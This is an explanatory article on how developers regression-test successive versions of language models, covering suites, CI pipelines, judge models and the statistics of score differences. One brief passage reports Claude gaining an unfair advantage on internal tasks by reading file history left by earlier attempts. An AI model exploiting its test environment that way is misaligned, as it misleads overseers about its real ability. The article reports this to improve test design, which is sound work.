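# Regression testing of language models: how developers re-evaluate each new version

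## What changes in a language model, and what is tested again

When software developers change a program, they routinely rerun old tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. This is called regression testing, and companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it for each new version of a model. A *regression* here is anything that the earlier version did acceptably and the new one does worse, such as a sum it now gets wrong or a harmful request it no longer refuses. To find regressions, developers run a fixed set of tests, the *regression suite*, on every new version and compare the results with those of an earlier version, the *baseline*.

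### How a model is made, and why one name covers many versions

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

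Post-training shapes how a language model responds to prompts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weighting affects how the finished model behaves.

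During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. A checkpoint that looks good enough to publish, together with its settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), becomes a *release candidate*.

Pre-training is slow and expensive, so developers do it rarely and repeat post-training often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch, each with new post-training, without changing the model's name. By 2026, one name could refer to two different models on the same day. When OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT on 6 August, its coding tool Codex kept the July versions, and OpenAI distinguished them by month in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The GPT-6 Sol and Luna that arrived in Codex in September are also separate from the models in the chat window, according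 to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

### Four kinds of change

New weights are the most obvious source of regressions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on the harder variant fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

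A change to the system prompt can make a model perform worse even if its weights stay the same. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described a line it added to the prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, on 16 April 2026. The line asked for no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final response. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests while removing prompt lines to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had removed the line by 20 April.

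Changes to default settings can also affect performance. In March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Users told the company that they would rather wait, and it reversed the change a month later.

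The last part that can change is the serving software, the programs that pass a request to the weights and return the answer. To users, a fault there looks the same as a worse model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and Luna handled pictures, and in its *Changelog* it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

### Who can test again

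The developer can re-test after any of these changes and can test the parts separately. OpenAI, for instance, runs its tests for prohibited content on the model without the product's filters, to see how the model behaves on its own.

A business that builds on someone else's model sends requests and receives answers through an interface (an API), so it can only test the provider's weights and serving software together with its own prompt. For these tests it needs a model that does not change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will never change, but it reserves the right to alter the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and says this occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. Other providers' model names may be designed to switch to new models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" did so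 in June, August and October 2026, and OpenAI recommends other names for finished products.

Fixing the version also works only temporarily, because providers retire old models. A customer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes a notice that OpenAI will shut down four dated GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026. The customer was running one of them in a live product and could not tell whether the undated name would keep working. Anyone in that position has to test a replacement by the provider's shutdown date.

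A business also needs to retest its own prompt when the model changes. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five successive models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. On one of their two datasets, a detailed instruction was the best prompt for the first four models, but on the fifth it fell 8.7 percentage points behind a short instruction with two worked examples. The paper's advice to record the prompt's version along with the model's still holds, although those models are now obsolete.

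### The parts of a regression suite

A suite has five parts. The *items* are the individual tests, each with an input and a definition of success. The *harness* is the software that sends the items to the model and collects its answers. A *grader* scores each answer; it may be a program, another model (a *judge model*) or a person. The *score* summarizes the grades, usually as the share of items passed or an average of points. The baseline supplies the number to compare the score with.

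Test items often come from past failures. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in the bug tracker and support queue. It distinguishes capability tests, which a model should mostly fail at first, leaving room for improvement, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. Once a model masters a capability test, the test can move into the regression suite.

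The test harness can distort results even when the model has not changed. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the file history left by earlier attempts, so each attempt should start from a clean environment. Results also depend on settings such as reasoning effort. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest available reasoning effort, where most usage happens, and its capability tests at the highest. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the published HealthBench values for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

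To get a valid baseline, a developer has to keep the old version running and test it again on the current suite, because its earlier scores may come from different tests. OpenAI compared the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, and warned readers against comparing its scores with those in earlier reports because its policies, graders and datasets had changed. Developers have little agreed practice to follow. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance open for comment until March 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

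### What the items look like

A program can check the answer to a maths item. If the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5, the program compares the final number in the reply with 533. Such graders are fast, cheap to run and consistent, but they can reject valid answers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing computational results, partly because the expected answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and the ambiguous tasks and ran the model in a less restrictive harness.

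For a coding item, the grader runs the model's code. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model must fix a program that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. Unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour, then test whether the login refuses both an empty password and a missing one. SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bug reports from Python projects, also requires that the fix not break any test that passed before, which is itself a regression test.

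A test item for refusals might ask for a message that would frighten a former partner into withdrawing a complaint to the police. The model should decline, perhaps offering legitimate help instead. A judge model checks the response against the developer's written policy, and OpenAI counts it as a pass if it contains nothing that the policy disallows. A model that refused everything would pass every such item, so the suite also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a request for a firm letter to a former partner about unpaid rent, which the model should write.

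Open questions have no single right answer, so the judge model scores responses against a list of criteria with points attached. For example, a question might read: "My father is 74 and has felt dizzy since he started a new blood-pressure tablet. What should he do?" An answer earns points for asking about falls or fainting and for advising a prompt call to the doctor or pharmacist, and loses points for telling him to stop the tablet on his own. HealthBench uses similar rubrics. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a matching bonus. Anthropic recommends having the judge model score each dimension separately, allowing it to reply "Unknown", and regularly comparing it with human experts.

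### One candidate, from checkpoint to release

OpenAI published results from several stages of testing for the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that reached ChatGPT in August 2026, following a process it had described a year earlier. After post-training, a candidate goes through offline tests, which involve no users, of maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk with it at length, looking for oddities that the automated tests miss. Safety tests can block the release. In these, OpenAI found Sol comparable to its predecessor in most categories of prohibited content, except gore and sexual content, and significantly worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations. The candidate then goes to a small number of users while the rest keep the old version, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Sol's online trial showed no increase in bad responses about self-harm.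 OpenAI released the model on 6 August and committed to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the offline and online results disagreed. If problems appear, the company can restore the previous version, as it did in April 2025 after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users.

### Why this is harder than testing ordinary software

Most programs produce the same output when given the same input. Testing tools for websites rely on this when they replay a user's clicks and compare the result with last time. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) questions whether such tools suit language models, whose answers to the same prompt can vary. The variation is mostly deliberate. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how likely it is to pick less probable words. Yet Ma and colleagues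 point out that outputs can differ even at temperature zero, where the software should always take the most likely word. A model that succeeds at a task three times out of four has only a 42% chance of passing three attempts in a row, so a single failure is weak evidence that a new version is worse.

Quality is also a matter of degree. In ordinary software, one failing test points to a bug. But every update to a language model changes some of its individual answers, so treating each change for the worse as a bug would stop every release. Ma and colleagues propose testing *slices*, groups of similar items, and raising an alarm only when a slice's score moves beyond a threshold. Somebody still has to choose the threshold and decide which losses to accept. For example, the October version of GPT-6 Luna was briefer and less accurate, and a person who wants a quick recipe will weigh that differently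 from one with a question about medication.

User complaints cannot establish whether a model has got worse, because users' standards change. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The votes date from 2023 and 2024, when models were improving quickly and users' expectations were rising with them. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could easily have mistaken that trend for a decline in the models.

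An engineer who edits one part of a conventional program can usually trace which other parts depend on it and run the tests for those. This isn't possible with a language model's weights, because training on one kind of example alters numbers used in answering every other kind. Ma and colleagues compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with its 2022 successor, text-davinci-003, using the same four prompting strategies. Accuracy at spotting toxic comments rose by 11.8% on average for general internet comments but fell by 16.8% for discussions on the programming site GitHub. The GitHub sample held only 174 discussions, but the drop appeared with every prompt. If one update can improve performance on one kind of text and worsen it on another for the same task, a developer can't safely decide beforehand which tests to skip. Anthropic came to a similar view about system prompts after a word limit in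 Claude Code's system prompt hurt coding, and it now intends to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to that prompt.

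## Running the tests automatically on every change

Anthropic plans to run a broad suite of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt, which only works if a program starts the tests and collects the results. Software engineers have done this for decades with *continuous integration*, and companies that test language models reuse many of the same tools.

### Continuous integration in ordinary software

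In continuous integration, every programmer on a team merges their work into one shared copy of the code at least once a day. After each merge, a server builds the program and runs its tests. *Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2024) counts a build as failed even if 99.9% of its tests pass. When a build fails, the team usually undoes the latest change so that everyone else can keep working from the last good version. Some teams test each change on a separate branch first and merge it only if the tests pass.

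Programmers wait for these results many times a day, so Fowler recommends a first round of tests that takes about ten minutes. Slower tests, such as those that use a real database, run in a later round that may take a couple of hours and may not cover every change. When the slow round finds a bug, the team adds a fast test for it to the first round. Agile Alliance's *Agile Glossary* traces the idea of a frequent, rough check to the "Daily Build and Smoke Test" that Microsoft used for Windows NT 3.0 in the 1990s.

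### What machine-learning engineers took from it

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), written at Google before chatbots built on large language models appeared, lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems, seven each for the data, the model, the infrastructure and monitoring after launch. A team earns half a point for a test it performs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with excellent monitoring and no data tests scores zero.

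Today's release checks developed directly from one of the 28 tests proposed by Breck and colleagues, which requires an automated system to inspect each newly trained model and approve or veto it before it reaches users. They recommend tight limits on how far a model may fall below the previous version, to catch sudden drops, and looser limits on its validation set results, to catch a slow decline over many versions. Another test requires separate scores for important groups of users, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%. No test was in use at more than 80% of the Google teams surveyed, and one team with a worldwide service realised during its interview that it could not have noticed poor predictions confined to one country.

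The ML Test Score leaves each team to work out how much test data it needs. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that calculates this. The developer writes a condition using the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that differ between them. For example, the condition might require the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate, or to change no more than 10% of predictions. The developer also states how reliable the result must be and how many versions the test set will be used for. The system then passes or fails each version, and requests a new test set once the old one has been used for that many versions.

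The amount of data can be very large. To measure one model's accuracy to within ε, with a probability δ of being wrong, a standard formula asks for

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

labelled examples, meaning items for which a person has marked the right answer. For a tolerance of one percentage point and 99.99% reliability, n is 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000. Testing 32 versions on the same set raises the figure to about 63,000 if the developers never see the results. If they do see them, it rises to about 157,000, because each result helps them fit the next version to that particular test set.

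Renggli and colleagues reduced the labelling by having people label only the items on which the two models disagree, since items that both models answer the same way cannot contribute to the difference in their accuracy. If a new version changes at most 10% of predictions, it needs about 2,200 labels, or three hours' work at five seconds each. They also replayed eight successive versions of an emotion classifier from a competition. All the conditions they tried selected the seventh version over the eighth, in line with the scores on the competition's test data, although the developer would have wanted the eighth accepted.

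These guarantees do not fully apply to chatbots. A classifier chooses from a short list, so it is easy to check whether two models gave the same answer, but two chat replies can differ in every word and be equally good. Teams that test language models therefore rely on graders, often with far fewer items than the formula requires, and can guarantee less about small differences.

### From a change to a report

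A change to the model's weights, prompt or settings can start a test run. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, also includes updates to the documents that a model consults. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a guide for teams that use Claude Code, describes running the tests whenever someone proposes a change to the tool's instruction files and again every night at 2 a.m. The nightly run can catch changes made outside the team's own files. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, tests its production models every day for signs of degradation. This step should turn a proposed change into a complete candidate, with its model, prompt and settings. A change that triggers no run is the hardest failure to notice.

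The quick test runs the candidate model on a small set of items and gives a result within minutes. GitLab's *AI Model Validation FY-25 Q1 Report* describes a ten-minute subset that lets engineers at the code-hosting company test every code change and every prompt before release. A quick test can catch obvious faults, such as empty replies or a tool that no longer responds, but it has too few items to detect a drop of two or three points. It also often fails for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an expired access key. Anthropic advises checking the task and its grader first if a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task.

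A candidate that passes goes on to the full suite, which grades every attempt and saves its transcript. GitHub described a suite of more than 4,000 tests when it was adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. For some of the tests, its engineers take about 100 working code projects, break them on purpose and check whether the model can repair them. For others, they ask the model more than 1,000 technical questions and use a judge model to grade its answers to the harder ones.

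In one test item from Anthropic's guide, an insurer's developers ask Claude Code to add logging to a program that reports the status of a claim. The test starts from the code as it stood before a person first did this job, and five checks examine the result, including one that looks for customers' details in the logs. The test script removes the checks from Claude's working folder so that the model cannot read them. Suppose a colleague then shortens the instruction file and deletes a line that forbids logging whole responses. The deletion looks safe because another safeguard keeps fields marked as personal out of the logs, but an unmarked free-text field contains a customer's name and phone number, and Claude now logs it. The check for customers' details fails, the other four pass, and the server blocks the change until someone restores the line.

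When tests run automatically, faults in the test environment can look like faults in the model. If many attempts share a machine with too little memory, they can all fail. The instructions can also conflict with the grader. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one. Anthropic notes that models following the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

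The longer trial exposes the candidate to conditions that a fixed suite leaves out. GitHub has some of its employees use a new model in their ordinary work. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Evaluation Guide* adds a load test, which imitates the volume of real traffic to see whether the provider can handle it. These trials produce opinions, response times and new failures to turn into test items. A weakness of staff trials is that employees resemble one another. Breck and colleagues criticised a Google team for relying on its own use of a product, which does not protect users who differ from the team. A company may follow the staff trial with a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first.

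The report compares the candidate's results with the baseline's and shows whether they meet the team's conditions. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* give two examples: at least 85% of explanations must be technically correct, and 95% of responses must arrive within three seconds. A condition is a *gate* if a version cannot advance without meeting it. Averages alone are hard to act on, so Anthropic's script prints the name of each failed check and the log line that caused the failure.

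### Filling and maintaining the suite

In Anthropic's pipeline, the team responsible for a production incident writes a test for it, which then stays in the suite. Anthropic suggests measuring how long this takes. If the incident is quick to reproduce, the new item belongs in the quick test, following Fowler's rule for software.

Other regression tests begin as capability tests. Suppose a team asks a model to move a small database without losing any records, and the model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts in January, 6 of 10 in March and 10 of 10 in June. After June, a drop to 7 of 10 would be a warning, so the team moves the task into the regression suite. Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

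Anthropic considers a test item good if two experts, working independently, would agree on every pass and fail. It also recommends writing a reference solution that satisfies all the graders, to prove that the task is possible. Other behaviours besides refusals also need both items that should trigger them and items that shouldn't. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

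Test suites also need people responsible for them. Anthropic has a dedicated team for the testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. Someone has to read the transcripts of failed tests too, because an improved model can fail an old test by finding a better answer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

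### Repeated attempts, flaky tests and choosing what to run

Since a model may pass an item once and fail it the next time, developers often run each item several times. Anthropic describes two metrics for these repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, *pass@k* is 1 − (1 − p)^k and *pass^k* is p^k.

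If the old version of a coding assistant fixes a certain bug in 90% of attempts and the new version in 80%, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) falls only from 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) falls much further, from 0.9³ = 72.9% to 0.8³ = 51.2%. pass@k suits a tool that can try several fixes and keep one that works, while pass^k suits an assistant that handles refunds, because every customer expects it to work. Developers have to calculate both metrics for each item and then average, because averaging first can give the wrong result. For example, a model that always solves half the items and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 50%, but cubing its average success rate would give 12.5%.

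Software engineers have a similar problem with *flaky tests*, which sometimes fail when nobody has changed the program. They treat flakiness as a defect in the test and try to remove it. With a language model, the variation usually comes from the model, and the developer wants to know how often it fails. This makes Fowler's strict rule hard to apply. If a suite has 40 items and the model passes each one 99% of the time, it will pass all 40 in only 67% of runs, so the gate would block an unchanged model about one time in three. Anthropic's sample script requires every item to pass, though the guide allows a lower threshold for a suite of 20 to 50 items.

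Engineers often deal with flaky tests by rerunning the failures, but this can hide a regression in a language model. A test whose success rate has fallen from 99% to 50% still has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three attempts. It is safer to run the old and new versions the same number of times and compare their success rates, using a threshold that allows for chance.

Developers of language models cannot safely skip tests in advance the way software teams do, so they run the cheap tests early and the expensive ones later. They can still skip some grading once the model has answered, because an answer identical to the baseline's keeps the baseline's grade. Similarly, ease.ml/ci needs no label when two models make the same prediction.

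### Recording the configuration

A score is only useful for comparison if the developer knows exactly what produced it. A complete record covers at least the following.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | The checkpoint, or the provider's dated model ID |
| Prompt | The full text, including tool descriptions and worked examples |
| Harness | Its version, and the versions of the programs it uses |
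| Grader | The program's version, or the judge model's ID, prompt and settings, with any reference answers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum answer length and number of attempts |
| Hardware limits | Memory, time limits, number of simultaneous runs and location of the machine |

The harness determines which tools a model has and how it uses them. At GitHub, a single harness serves Copilot's command-line tool, its app and its code review, so one edit can affect results in all of them. GitLab recommends running speed tests from a cloud machine because an engineer's internet connection distorts the timings, although when it wrote its guide, somebody still had to start these runs by hand.

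Fowler advises programmers to request a particular version of any outside component, never "the latest version". Anthropic's sample script instead installs the newest release of Claude Code for every run, so a failure could come from either the team's instructions or a new release. To catch such releases early, a team can run the suite on both the recorded release and the newest one. If the suite fails only on the newest, that release is the likely cause.

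### When the judge changes

An updated judge model can make it seem as though the model under test has got worse. Suppose the judge passed 820 of a baseline's 1,000 answers last month, and the provider has since replaced it with a stricter version. If the new judge passes 795 of a new candidate's answers to the same questions, the report shows a drop of 2.5 percentage points and the gate blocks the release.

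The developer can check this by giving the baseline's saved answers to the new judge. If the new judge passes 780 of them, the baseline's score on the new scale is 78%, and the candidate is 1.5 points better. This only works if the developer kept the answers as well as the scores. The check doesn't show which judge is right. The new judge might give the candidate higher grades for its style, for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so people need to grade a sample, especially the answers the two judges graded differently. GitHub chooses a judge with a good track record and routinely audits its grades.

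### Airbnb's pipeline

Scores can change even when the judge stays the same. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht reports that a judge's scores at Airbnb drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the team hoped to detect improvements of only 1 to 3%. The judge compared answers with reference answers written by another model, and about three-quarters of the reference answers changed each time the team regenerated them.

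Airbnb avoids repeating work by storing each reference answer and each score. It reuses a score only if the item, the model's answer, the judge's configuration and the measure are all the same. More than half of the answers from different candidates were identical, so the judge had much less to grade. A run that crashes at item 8,000 can resume from there. Because the judge's configuration is part of the stored record, a new judge has to grade everything again, and its scores cannot mix with the old ones.

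Faster tests let Airbnb make smaller repairs. Retraining the large set of add-on weights that adapts its base model took days, so engineers now fix a single fault with a much smaller patch that trains in under an hour on one processor. A patch must cause no regression in areas that experts have reviewed, and people must check any answers the system is highly uncertain about. The patch then goes out as a canary release with automatic rollback. The whole cycle takes less than a day. Because patches can interfere with one another, engineers merge those that affect similar inputs and retrain when too many accumulate.

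Every release candidate must also handle a small set of realistic inputs from start to finish. Airbnb added this test because parts that worked separately could still fail together, for example when an early step cut off a field that the model needed. The set includes past incidents and deliberately over-represents less common languages and types of input. Saberidokht doesn't report how many regressions the pipeline caught or missed, so the account is better evidence of its speed than of its accuracy.

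Storing scores makes a comparison repeatable but doesn't make the judge more reliable. Saberidokht rejects majority voting over several judgements because the vote converges on the judge's usual opinion, which may be wrong. But a stored score is a single judgement, and if it was a fluke, every later run will reuse it. Airbnb therefore also changes the judge and the sample of items, and trusts a difference between two candidates only if it holds up under those changes.

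## Telling a real drop in score from noise

A release candidate will nearly always score differently from its baseline, because even two runs of the same model rarely get the same score. Suppose that on a suite of 1,000 items, the old version gets 800 right (80%) and the new one gets 780 right (78%). The new version gets 60 items wrong that the old one got right, and 40 right that the old one got wrong. To decide whether the model has become worse, the developer needs to know how much such a score varies by chance.

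### Where the variation comes from

The choice of questions is one source of noise. A different 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given the same model a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unlimited pool of possible questions. The test score then estimates the model's average over the whole pool, which is what the developer wants to know.

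A model's random sampling also adds noise to its score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

Graders also vary. A judge model can grade the same answer differently on two occasions, and two judge models can disagree about it consistently.

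The computing environment affects any test in which the model runs programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by typing commands on a computer. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources, in six steps from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended limits to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

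Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes, and the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while crashes and similar errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the model could use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points to the score. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in its version 4.0.

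Unlike a leaderboard reader, a developer comparing two of its own versions can run both on identical machines during the same hours, so most of the environment's effect is the same for both.

### The standard error of a score

The *standard error* measures how far a score typically lands from the value it would have over the whole pool of questions. For n items marked right or wrong, with a share p correct, it is

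SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the old version's score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 77.5% to 82.5%. For the new version's score of 78%, the standard error is 1.31 points and the interval runs from 75.4% to 80.6%.

A score's standard error reflects both the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second part. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers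 can remove the third that comes from the choice of questions. Four answers to each of 1,000 questions should not be counted as 4,000 independent results, because answers to the same question are related.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. It can turn a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one that it always gets right. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance due to the questions, and repeating the same questions cannot reduce that variance.

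### Comparing two versions item by item

The crudest comparison treats the two scores as though the versions had answered different questions. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.26² + 1.31²), or 1.82 points. The 2-point drop is 1.1 standard errors, and two equally good versions would differ by that much or more about 27% of the time, so on this evidence the developer would see no reason to worry.

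But both versions answered the same questions, and 900 of the 1,000 results did not change. A *paired* comparison ignores the variation that those 900 items would otherwise add. Give each item a value of −1 if the new version lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 if nothing changed. If d is the share of items that changed and D is the average value, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((d − D²) / n) = √((0.1 − 0.0004) / 1,000)

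which is 1.0 point. The drop is now two standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from 4.0 points down to 0.04. Miller shows that pairing helps whenever two models tend to find the same questions hard. Successive versions of one model usually do.

*McNemar's test* does the same job using only the changed items. If the versions are equally good, a changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the 100 changes should behave like 100 coin tosses. With 60 losses and 40 gains the test statistic is

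(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a split at least this uneven (the p-value) would be about 0.046. This is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the developer would call the drop statistically significant.

The result is narrow, though. Calculating the coin tosses exactly gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and so does the small-count correction in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software tool for comparing evaluations. When the verdict depends on which textbook version of a test the developer uses, collecting more data is sensible. A significant result would also concern only the average, and individual lost items (*negative flips*), such as the 60 here, can matter even when gains outnumber them.

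### Items that come in groups

All of these statistical tests assume that the items are independent, but often they are not. A reading test may put ten questions about one passage, and MGSM, a multilingual maths test, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. If a new version misreads a passage, it may answer every question about it wrongly, and the simple formula would count that one misreading as ten separate pieces of evidence.

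*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. The developer takes each item's difference between the versions, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each group. The standard error is

SE = (1/n) √(sum over groups of (group total)²)

The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one if the items in a group change independently, because their deviations tend to cancel. If the items always change together, their deviations add up and each group counts as a single item.

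In the example, suppose the 1,000 items are four questions on each of 250 documents, and changes within a document have a correlation of 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.26 points. The 2-point drop is then only 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.11, and is no longer significant. The correction can be much larger. When Miller applied it to the scores of Anthropic models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It almost doubled on MGSM and rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

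Adding questions about the same documents is a poor way to make a suite more precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) addresses this planning problem. It cites a 2025 position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, which warns against relying on the normal approximation behind these formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Prompts and judges

The standard error shrinks towards zero as the suite grows, but the score also depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge model, and adding items doesn't average those out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models grade responses to 141 safety prompts, with five wordings of the judging prompt, three temperatures and eight repetitions, for a total of 50,760 calls costing about $12. Disagreement between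 judges over particular items accounted for 44% of the variance, and wording for 4%. Nearly all of the disagreement came from a small number of borderline responses. Messing projects that three judges and three wordings, used once each, would halve the standard error at nine times the cost, and that the full design would improve it by only another 3% at 120 times the cost.

A larger sample can make the reported uncertainty less accurate. Using 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Messing checked how often a 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all his judges and prompts. With 100 comparisons, it did so about as often as it should, but with 2,000 it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result from that one judge and prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, summarizes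 Messing's results as showing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the old version's score of 80%, its real standard error would be between 2.1 and 3.2 points instead of 1.26.

A judge's bias should distort the comparison between versions less than it distorts each version's score. If the judge scores both versions too low by the same amount, the error cancels in the difference. It doesn't cancel if the judge's scores favor one version's style, and Messing's method does not measure such interactions between the judge and the model under test. Grading both sets of answers again with a judge from another company is a reasonable check.

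Some published intervals leave out even the variation from the choice of items. The intervals on Terminal-Bench 2.0's leaderboard include only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's wider intervals separate none. Developers can use the narrower intervals in regression testing to check whether a new version does worse on those 89 tasks, but not whether it is worse at that kind of work.

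### How many items a test needs

Before running a comparison, a developer can calculate how small a drop it would be able to detect. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drop is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one will fall short half the time. To raise the alarm 80% of the time, the true drop has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. The paired standard error is roughly √(d/n) when the drop is small, so the smallest detectable drop δ is

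δ = 2.8 √(d / n)

and solving for the number of items gives

n = 7.84 d / δ²

The table shows the items needed, rounded to whole numbers, for different shares of changed items.

| Drop to detect | 5% of items change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,680 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 436 | 871 | 1,742 |
| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 627 |

A suite of 1,000 items, with 10% of them changing result between versions, can reliably detect a drop of 2.8 points. It would detect a true drop of 2 points only about half the time, so the borderline result in the example is unsurprising for a suite of that size. Halving the detectable drop takes four times as many items.

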